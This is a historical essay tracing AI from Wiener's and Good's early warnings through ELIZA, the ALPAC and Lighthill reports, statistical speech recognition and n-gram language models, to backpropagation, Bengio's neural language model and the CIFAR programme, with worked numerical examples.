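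Wiener's article reached scientists in every field, but no sponsor or laboratory appears to have changed its plans because of it. ARPA opened its computing office two years later and greatly increased the money available. Wiener had asked for people's understanding of machines to develop as fast as the machines' performance, but he did not propose an experiment that ARPA could fund or a limit it could impose. The danger also seemed remote when the best chess programs played like fair amateurs. By October 1964 the business magazine Fortune was treating the fear as folklore. Its article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) opened with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, a story Wiener had also used.

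### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had also worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. He published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) in Advances in Computers, a series of long technical surveys. Its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine," so Good was arguing for building one. His argument has four steps:

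1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

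Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further assumption about how hard each new machine is to design. If every generation of machines builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows about 117-fold after 50 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 22%. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he did not show why improvements would keep coming fast enough.

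Good did answer a different objection, which B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent for twice the price. This was a guess, but Bowden had overlooked the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine.

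Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. Somebody had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, £100 million, to build it. That is a billionth of a megakeynes, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost on average. This calculation counts only the good outcome, but Good acknowledged that the value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant. If a disaster would do as much harm as a success would do good, the project is worthwhile only if success is more likely than disaster, which depends on whether the machine is docile.

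Good did not explain how to make the machine docile. After the opening pages, most of his paper is about memory, meaning and how groups of brain cells might work together. He expected the machine to contain a huge artificial neural network, learn from reinforcement and need a strong command of ordinary language. This description fits the systems of 2026 better than most forecasts of the time do.

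No funder came close to the sums Good had in mind. At the time, £100 million was about $280 million, some 120 times the annual budget of Project MAC. Good found it curious that people so seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. The idea had its main influence decades later, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg took it up.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and applied a rule attached to the most important one. One rule replaced "I am" at the start of a sentence with "How long have you been", so "I am unhappy" became "How long have you been unhappy". If the program found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, who can reasonably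 turn a patient's statements into questions without knowing anything about the subject.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA, now often called the first chatbot, as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation. He soon saw an example when his secretary tried the program and, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room. He first told this story as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. By 1976 such reactions disturbed him, and he wrote that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a line reproduced in *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*. People have reacted similarly to later chatbots. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recalls that OpenAI's head of safety described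 a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT and likened it to therapy.

Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers should not do certain things even if they could. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976), reduced the case to two premises: that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language. It would follow that nobody should give computers tasks that need understanding and empathy. The book also warned that programs were becoming too complex for anyone to understand, so that managers and doctors no longer felt responsible for decisions the programs made.

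### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, wrote a hostile review. According to Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic posts at MIT lay behind the book. McCarthy also thought one of the book's main points was that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied by quoting page 210 of the book, where he had written that he saw no way to limit how intelligent a computer could become. He claimed that a computer would experience the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters.

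McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed mainly about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that treatment by a machine would lead patients to think of themselves as objects. McCarthy's test is clearer, because people can measure whether patients recover. But recovery from symptoms would not show whether the treatment had changed how patients saw themselves, and Weizenbaum had no study of that in 1976.

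They also argued about misuse. The Defense Department was funding research on speech recognition, and McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of saying that the department wanted to listen in on telephone calls. Weizenbaum denied saying this. He had written that the department saw the work as a step towards an automated battlefield, and added his own opinion that governments would use the technology for snooping once they had it. He cited a 1975 New York Times report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted cables and telexes. Those computers worked as intended, so better control over them would not have helped the people under surveillance.

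The geneticist Joshua Lederberg reviewed Weizenbaum's book for the New York Times Book Review, which accepted the review but, as far as he knew, never printed it. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, noted that his, McCarthy's and Buchanan's reviews had been "widely discussed via the networks" before Stanford planned to issue them together. Lederberg changed one sentence in his review after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended meaning. Weizenbaum told Buchanan that September that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change anything.

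There is no evidence that the book led any laboratory to give up a project, and its approach made that unlikely. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce work with irreversible side effects that they could not fully foresee. Buchanan objected that this would rule out almost anything interesting enough to matter in the next century. Weizenbaum also said he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to refuse when their "inner voice" told them an act was wrong. Buchanan pointed out that other people cannot know what a scientist's conscience has told him, and would not feel much safer because he had consulted it.

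Buchanan did take up the complaint about responsibility, but as an engineering problem that researchers could work on without giving anything up. He asked how a program could show a manager its reasoning and limits clearly enough for the manager to accept responsibility for the result.

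## Funding cuts and the rise of speech recognition, 1966–2003

AI researchers lost funding because of disappointing results, not because of these warnings. From the mid-1960s, officials in the United States and Britain began to question what they had gained from funding machines meant to translate, recognize speech and reason, and in several cases they stopped the funding. People in the field later called such periods AI winters. By 1970, speech recognition had one of the worst reputations in AI. The researchers who revived it used a program that predicts the next word from the words before it, as today's language models do.

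### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for research on machine translation for about ten years, mainly because they wanted to read Soviet science. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM had raised hopes with a program that translated Russian sentences into readable English, although Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that its designers had built it to handle one restricted set of sentences. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, chaired the committee.

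The committee judged the research by its practical value rather than its scientific interest, since practical value was what most of the money had been for. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) therefore begins with the supply of human translators, which it found to be plentiful. About 500 people had registered for translation work with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The whole government spent only about $13 million a year on translation. Scientists could learn to read Russian papers in their own field in 200 hours or less.

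Machines were not yet competing with human translators. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed editors to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones. In tests on physics papers, people reading uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One program could not choose between the meanings of a word and printed several, so a list of plants included "onion/bow". J.C.R. Licklider, who had started ARPA's support for AI and now worked at IBM, told the committee that he would not advise the company to set up a translation service of this kind.

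Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor, but he criticizes the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some of them still prototypes, with the specially prepared demonstration of 1954, and for considering only the American government's need to read Russian. The report's best-known figure, $20 million of public money in ten years, is probably too high. Hutchins puts American spending on machine translation research nearer $12 million to $13 million, because much of the military money seems to have been spent on computer equipment.

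The ALPAC report also gets too much of the blame for ending machine translation research, which was already in decline. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had finished in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown, which the committee criticised by name, had received no money since 1963. Two committee members had worked on machine translation themselves and become disillusioned. After the report, the University of Texas kept its project going until 1975. But the report made the decline very hard to reverse, and little new work replaced the projects that closed. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, counted only a small number of American institutions still active, and substantial government funding did not return for about twenty years.

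Pierce still supported some research on language. In a statement printed with the report, he asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres. He wrote that some of this work had to be large in scale because experiments with "miniature models of language" had proved seriously deceptive. He was much harsher about speech recognition. *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary by Liberman (2010), quotes a letter Pierce published in 1969 that compared people who built speech recognisers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they made elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failures. He thought no machine could type whatever anyone said unless it knew the language about as well as a native speaker.

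According to Liberman, this letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. For about a decade, most American companies and universities either worked on very limited problems, such as recognising a few isolated words from one speaker, or stayed out of the field.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics famous for his work on fluids, had no background in AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

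Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation: programs that take over a particular job, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
- B, "building robots", which was also meant to be a bridge between the other two: programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial setting, such as a chessboard or a table with coloured blocks.
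- C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system: models that test theories in psychology and neurobiology.

Lighthill found respectable progress in A and C, though much less than people had promised. Research in B had no practical use of its own, so he judged it by what it contributed to the other two, and thought it contributed little. If B failed to connect A and C, AI was not really a single subject. He expected A and C to separate over the next 25 years and join the fields that used them.

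Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by searching has to consider sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. In a game with 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead, so better hardware would not make such a general method practical. Lighthill argued that programs succeeded only when people had put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, and that most of the intelligence then came from the programmers.

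Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research. This research aimed to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, a scientific question whether or not the answer helps a factory or a neurologist. John McCarthy made the same objection in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors, so people can study looking ahead without studying either. This is a good answer to Lighthill's classification, which left out what AI researchers considered their main work.

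McCarthy was less convincing about the combinatorial explosion. He pointed out that researchers had known about it from the beginning and that heuristics are devices for reducing it. But in 1973 nobody had heuristics that worked well across many subjects, and McCarthy admitted that some of his colleagues had been too optimistic about finding them. He also accused the field of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without explaining how the program works. Overall, he judged AI to have been "only moderately successful".

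Lighthill and McCarthy both underestimated learning from data. Lighthill thought a program could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits, and he called the money already spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". McCarthy listed statistical decision theory among the mathematical ideas that had turned out to have little relevance to AI, shortly before statistics became the basis of speech recognition.

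Lighthill's survey was also less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from Lighthill's papers that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, calls the steer quite strong and links it to the council's worries about cost, since Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers. The council also had reason to be wary of Edinburgh, where members of Donald Michie's department were quarrelling over administration and access to machines. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the department's leading scientists, sided with Lighthill in a published reply.

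This doesn't prove that the council dictated the verdict. Agar also shows that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. That belief would have made him hard on category B anyway. Even the three categories may have come from inside the field. In a mid-1960s report for the council, Michie had drawn AI as two areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it.

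Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. The next large British effort, part of the Alvey Programme, followed a review meeting in 1982.

### Did the reports cause the cuts?

Lighthill's survey was also read in Washington, where a Defense Department panel examined the AI research at ARPA, now renamed DARPA, and raised some of the same criticisms. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. But the agency had begun to tighten its control before Lighthill wrote his survey. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget, so officials and Congress could see what it cost. The Mansfield Amendment then added to the pressure to show a military use. The National Research Council found that funding for MIT, Stanford and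 Carnegie Mellon hardly fell as a result, although researchers had to write more reports and show more tangible results.

In each case, the funders were dissatisfied before the experts reported. The effect of a report seems to have depended on how many other sponsors a field had. British university scientists relied mainly on one research council, and American translation research relied on three agencies that had agreed to coordinate their spending, so a single bad review could cut off most of their funding. American AI had funding from DARPA, other federal agencies and some companies, and its professional association kept growing through the 1970s. "Winter" fairly describes what happened to machine translation in the United States and to basic AI research in Britain, but it is a poor description of American AI as a whole in that decade.

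DARPA's demand for practical results at first reduced AI funding but later increased it by far more. In 1983 the agency announced the Strategic Computing Program and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. The money was meant to produce a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60% of it went to industry. Federal spending on AI, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, when more than two-thirds of it was for applied work.

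Many of the companies that joined the boom sold expert systems, which apply written rules supplied by human specialists. An early example, MYCIN at Stanford, helped doctors diagnose blood infections. Some firms reported large savings, but others found the systems brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make the rules obsolete. The contractors on the main Strategic Computing projects struggled to meet their widely publicised milestones. Meanwhile, cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for the expensive computers that several new firms had designed for AI programs. By the early 1990s, the government's interest in high-performance computing had shifted from AI towards problems such as weather modelling.

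Missed targets and unsold machines were enough to cause this second AI winter, without a report like Pierce's or Lighthill's. This suggests that the earlier cuts might well have come without those reports, though perhaps later and less completely.

### Speech recognition at ARPA and IBM

Roberts started ARPA's speech programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and Licklider, reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of people in a quiet room. ARPA paid $3 million a year for five years. Most of the researchers gave their programs rules of English and information about the speaker and the topic, hoping the programs could work out unclear words from what the speaker was likely to want to say.

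Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, so the researchers and ARPA's managers argued about whether the programme had succeeded, and the agency did not fund the second five years that Roberts had intended. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls instead that the programme was declared a success when it ended. He thought the task was too easy because the test sentences came from an artificial grammar that left, on average, the equivalent of only two equally likely words at each point.

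Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist from Cornell University, went to IBM for the summer of 1972 and stayed for two decades. IBM took up speech recognition because its managers feared that customers would soon have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a great deal more.

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, the basic problem of Claude Shannon's information theory. The recogniser receives a sound, A, and looks for the string of words, W, that makes this product as large as possible:

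P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that somebody saying those words would produce that sound, which the group estimated from recordings. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. The group coined the term "language model" for its estimate of this second factor. If "the ship left port" and "the ship left pork" sound almost the same, only the second factor can separate them.

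At first the group also used sentences from an artificial grammar, for which the second factor is known exactly. Around 1978 it moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist who had worked with the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" of English, but never did. John Cocke, one of IBM's computer designers, suggested counting sequences of three words instead.

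James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, had developed a similar method inside ARPA's programme. Their Dragon system also used the probability of one word following another, and Jelinek considered it clearly the best of ARPA's recognisers. Two groups with different sponsors had therefore reached much the same idea within a few years, and Shannon had described the basic approach in 1948, so its discovery probably did not depend on any one decision. But IBM's continued funding was needed to develop it further. The Bakers later worked at IBM, where one of their programs took about an hour to decode a sentence on a mainframe. By 1984 Jelinek's group at IBM had a system called Tangora that worked in almost real time, provided that the speaker had trained it and paused between words.

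### How an n-gram model works

IBM's language model was an n-gram model, in which n is the length of the word sequences that the program counts. The simplest useful version counts pairs. Suppose that the training text consists of four sentences:

- the ship left port
- the ship left early
- the crew left port
- the crew saw the port

"The" occurs five times and is followed by "ship" twice, so the estimated probability of "ship" after "the" is 2/5, or 0.4. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other pairs.

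The new sentence "the ship saw the port" causes a problem. "Saw" never follows "ship" in the training text, so its estimated probability is zero. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the whole sentence also gets zero, and the recogniser would reject it however clearly somebody said it. Jelinek's group dealt with this by smoothing, which mixes the frequency of the pair with the frequency of the single word:

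P(word | previous word) = 0.8 × pair frequency + 0.2 × word frequency

The two weights have to add up to 1. Researchers normally choose the values that work best on text they have kept out of the counts, and 0.8 and 0.2 are only an illustration. "Saw" is one of the 17 words in the training text, so its probability after "ship" becomes 0.2 × 1/17, or about 0.012. If the first "the" is given, the model has four words to predict:

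| Word to predict | Pair frequency | Word frequency | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" after "the" | 2/5 | 2/17 | 0.344 |
| "saw" after "ship" | 0/2 | 1/17 | 0.012 |
| "the" after "saw" | 1/1 | 5/17 | 0.859 |
| "port" after "the" | 1/5 | 3/17 | 0.195 |

The product of the four probabilities is about 0.00068. The group also invented a measure called perplexity, which turns such a product into an average for each word:

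perplexity = (1 / product)^(1 / number of words predicted) = (1 / 0.00068)^(1/4) ≈ 6.2

This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 6.2 equally likely words. That is hardly better than guessing, since the whole vocabulary has seven words. "The crew left early" is also missing from the training text, but all its pairs appear there, and its perplexity is only 2.9. Laboratories today track the natural logarithm of perplexity as the loss of their language models.

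A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and most of the sensible ones will be missing from any collection of office letters. The remedy was to add more text, which nobody had to understand or write rules for, because the program only had to count the sequences again.

### Shared data and scored competitions

Pierce had complained that work on speech recognition was "an experience, not an experiment". Jelinek's group, however, could run two methods on the same recordings, count the errors and keep the better one. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, turned this practice into a competition between research groups. Every group received the same training material and task, and a program scored the results using a formula everyone knew in advance.

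Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to convince sceptics that nobody was fooling them this time. The argument over the Harpy test gave the agency another reason to set the test rules in advance. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the scores rose a little every year, and Wayne's programme could use them to justify decades of steady funding even without a hugely successful product.

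The competitions needed data, and Jelinek had been trying to get others to share the cost of collecting it. In 1987 he visited Jack Schwartz, Wayne's superior at DARPA, to ask for a large American collection of text. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which was based at the University of Pennsylvania. That same year IBM commissioned the University of Lancaster in England to mark up the grammar of many sentences. Jelinek wanted quantity even if quality suffered somewhat, and expected the errors to cancel out. He recalls that Lancaster housewives did the work, led by someone who had dropped out of high school. IBM also gave away its matched English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Jelinek's group had used them to apply its statistical method to machine translation, a field largely abandoned after the ALPAC report.

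These contests favoured methods that improve with data. When new recordings or text arrived, a statistical team could rerun its training program and expect a better score. A team that relied on written rules had to pay experts to revise them, and each new rule could conflict with old ones. Automatic scoring gave credit for correct words, but not for a convincing account of how people understand speech. A researcher with a new statistical idea could enter at little expense because the data and the test already existed.

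Some researchers had doubts at first. Fernando Pereira, who later worked at Google, first met Jelinek at a DARPA workshop where Jelinek was pressing for language research to rely more on data. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Pereira says he was already exploring such ideas but was "not fully convinced". The National Research Council reports a more general worry that every group quickly adopted whatever had won, which spread good techniques but may have narrowed the range of approaches tried. An idea that scored poorly for several years before it worked would have been hard to defend. Other fields still copied the arrangement, most famously with ImageNet, a later collection of labelled photographs.

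In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, released a program that took dictation in continuous speech and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. It came close to the machine Pierce had thought impossible, even though it knew English far less well than a native speaker does.

### A neural network that predicts the next word

N-gram models treat words as unrelated labels, a basic weakness that more data did not remove. In the example above, "ship" and "crew" both appear between "the" and "left", so they probably behave alike in other ways. But the pair "crew saw" in the training text did not make "ship saw" more likely.

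In 1957, Noam Chomsky used unseen word sequences to argue against statistical models of language. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, but he reasoned that a statistical model would have to rule out both equally because neither had ever occurred in English. This is true of a model that only counts exact sequences, but Pereira showed in 2000 that it is not true of all statistical models. His model sorted words into classes, so it could learn that words like "green" tend to come before words like "ideas" without having seen that pair.

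Jelinek's group had tried to add this kind of knowledge by using the parts of speech of the preceding words to help predict the next one, but this did not help. More elaborate ways of grouping contexts helped somewhat, but not enough to justify the added complexity.

Yoshua Bengio, Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin, at the University of Montreal, found a better way in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their network learned which words were similar while it was learning to predict:

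1. Every word in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, between 30 and 100 of them in the main experiments.
2. To predict the next word, the program looks up the lists for the previous few words and joins them end to end.
3. A layer of units combines these numbers, and an output layer gives a score to every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
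4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights of the network, and also the lists of numbers themselves, to make the word that really came next more probable.

Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists, because similar lists give good predictions for both. The network's output changes smoothly with its input, so what it learns about one word also affects its predictions for words with similar lists. Bengio and his colleagues gave the example that seeing a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom should lead the network to treat a sentence about a dog running in a room as more likely. Similarly, a network that had learned that "ship" and "crew" were alike could give a reasonable probability to "ship saw".

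The design also eased what Lighthill had called the combinatorial explosion. With a vocabulary of 17,000 words, adding a word of context to an n-gram model multiplies the number of possible sequences by 17,000. In the network, an extra word adds only one more list of numbers to the input and the weights that connect it.

On a collection of about a million words of American English, the best version of the network had a perplexity of 252, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model (lower is better). With about 14 million words of Associated Press news as training data, the figures were 109 and 117. In both cases, the best version averaged the network's predictions with those of an ordinary three-word model, so the old method still contributed something.

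The improvement required a lot of computation. Five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors, mainly because the network had to calculate a score for every word in the vocabulary each time it predicted one. In the news experiment, it also used no more than five preceding words, while later designs, above all the transformer of 2017, could use far more. N-gram models needed little more than counting, and most speech and translation systems kept using them for years.

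## The return of neural networks, 1986–2013

The Montreal group could train its word-predicting network because researchers had found a way to correct the units between the input and the output, which Rosenblatt and Widrow had failed to do in the 1960s. David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, at the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton, at Carnegie Mellon University, made the method famous with their 1986 paper *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. After some years of excitement, most researchers moved on to other methods. Neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when two of Hinton's students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

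### Backpropagation in a very small network

Rumelhart and his colleagues replaced the on-or-off units of the 1960s with units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the total of the weighted inputs rises:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The slope of this curve is output × (1 − output), so a program can calculate how much a small change in the total would change the output.

An example network has one input, two intermediate units, A and B, and one output unit. The input is 1, and the output should also be 1. The weights from the input are 0.5 to A and −0.5 to B. The weights into the output unit are 1 from A and −1 from B.

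In the forward pass, A outputs 0.622 and B outputs 0.378. The output unit receives 0.622 − 0.378 = 0.244 and outputs 0.561, which is 0.439 below the target of 1. The paper measures error as half the squared difference, here ½ × 0.439², or 0.096.

The backward pass starts at the output unit and asks how the error would change if that unit's total went up slightly:

(0.561 − 1) × 0.561 × 0.439 = −0.108

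The minus sign means that a higher total would reduce the error. The slope for each weight into the output unit is this signal times the value carried by that connection. That gives −0.108 × 0.622 = −0.067 for the weight from A and −0.108 × 0.378 = −0.041 for the weight from B.

The next step is the one that Widrow and others had looked for. Nobody has said what A and B should output, but the program knows how strongly each of them affects the output unit. It therefore passes the signal back along each connection, multiplying it by the weight and by the slope of the intermediate unit's own curve:

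- A: −0.108 × 1 × 0.622 × 0.378 = −0.025
- B: −0.108 × (−1) × 0.378 × 0.622 = 0.025

Because the input is 1, these are also the slopes for the weights into A and B. With a step size of 1, each weight moves by its slope in the direction that lowers the error.

| Connection | Old weight | Slope | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.525 |
| Input to B | −0.5 | 0.025 | −0.525 |
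| A to output | 1 | −0.067 | 1.067 |
| B to output | −1 | −0.041 | −0.959 |

The output rises to 0.578 and the error falls to 0.089. A deeper network repeats the backward step for every layer. One backward pass takes about as much calculation as a forward pass and gives the slopes for all the weights at once. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each weight. For a network the size of the one that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, that would be 60 million passes per example.

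### What the 1986 paper showed

Rumelhart and his colleagues tested the method on problems that a single layer cannot solve. In one, the network had to detect whether a row of six inputs, each on or off, was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, a network with only two intermediate units had found a solution. Inputs in mirror positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical pattern summed to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which ensured that no other pattern summed to zero.

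A second test used two family trees with the same structure, one of 12 English people and one of 12 Italians. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relatives. The trees contained 104 such facts. After training on 100 of them, the network got the other four right. It described each person with six units. Without being given the categories, it had learned to use one unit to separate the English from the Italians, another to separate the generations and a third to separate the branches of the family. Bengio's lists of numbers for words worked in much the same way 17 years later.

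Four held-out facts made a small test, and Minsky and Papert were unimpressed. In 1988 they pointed out that another of the group's networks had to be shown examples 45,200 times to learn parity, the odd-or-even problem from *Perceptrons*, for four inputs. "Is this a good result or a bad result?" they asked. They expected the method to do worse on larger problems, because a procedure that only makes small changes that reduce error can get stuck before it finds the best solution. Rumelhart and his colleagues admitted the risk, but said that in practice their networks rarely got stuck at a poor solution, especially if they had a few more connections than they needed. Nobody had yet trained a large network, so neither side could prove its case about them.

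### Earlier inventors

Rosenblatt had used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but had no working rule for it. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the 1960s to plan a system's path over time. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method for calculating slopes by working backwards through a computation, but did not apply it to neural networks.

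Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, wanted to apply backpropagation to neural networks. In about 1970 he met Minsky and offered the method as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. Olazaran later interviewed both men about the meeting. Werbos said Minsky had called the work unpromising. Minsky remembered the idea too, and still thought it "not a good discovery" because it learned slowly and couldn't learn anything difficult. Werbos's thesis committee accepted the method only after he had applied it to forecasting in political science.

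Werbos also believed his idea had reached Rumelhart's group by word of mouth. In 1981 he had proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, who turned him down and later worked at the foundation that helped pay for the 1986 research. Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of Werbos until well after publication. The 1986 paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants independently, which makes it quite believable that Rumelhart's group also found the idea independently.

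Minsky and Papert gave different answers about whether the revival could have come 15 years earlier. Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert said that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. I think Papert's answer is better for experiments of that size. It counts against the view that hardware decided everything, because the method was available and the machines could run it, but the people who might have used it had lost interest. Minsky's answer fits what came afterwards, because useful applications did need far more computation.

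### The lean years

The first major application was reading handwritten digits. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, Bell Laboratories began with training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, and in 1996 the company NCR built the technology into its cheque readers. LeCun led much of this work, and Bengio joined it as a postdoctoral researcher. Their convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image to detect the same pattern, such as a short vertical stroke, at every position. The filter needs few weights because it reuses them at each position.

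Neural networks did less well on other problems. In the smooth units of 1986, the slope of the output curve never exceeds 0.25. If the weights are around 1, a signal travelling back through seven layers shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. Meanwhile Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues, also at Bell Laboratories, developed support vector machines, which separate categories with the widest possible margin. Their training has a single best solution that a program can reliably find. On the small data sets of the 1990s, they often matched or beat neural networks with less manual tuning.

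The field's low standing made the work harder. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières write in *Neurons spike back* that the symbolic camp had long "mocked and ostracized" neural networks. That hostility explains only part of the low standing, because by the 2000s the strongest competing methods also learned from data. According to Metz (2021) in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, researchers who kept working on neural networks often replaced the words "neural network" in their papers with something less likely to annoy reviewers. The University of Toronto, where Hinton had moved in 1987, refused for years to hire a second professor to work with him. He imagined his colleagues thinking that "one crazy person working on this was enough".

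### The CIFAR programme

Hinton had left the United States partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's missile defence plan. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays scholars at different universities to work on shared questions, quotes him as saying that its fellowship was another reason.

In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its purpose was to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans" (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). LeCun and Andrew Ng of Stanford were early members. Hinton ran the programme for ten years. The members met regularly, and in 2005 they held a week-long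 summer school for 28 participants.

The programme's budget is uncertain. The website *AI in Canada* puts it at roughly one million Canadian dollars a year, while CIFAR's own history of the programme gives no figure. That amount could pay for travel, meetings and some research time, but not for several laboratories.

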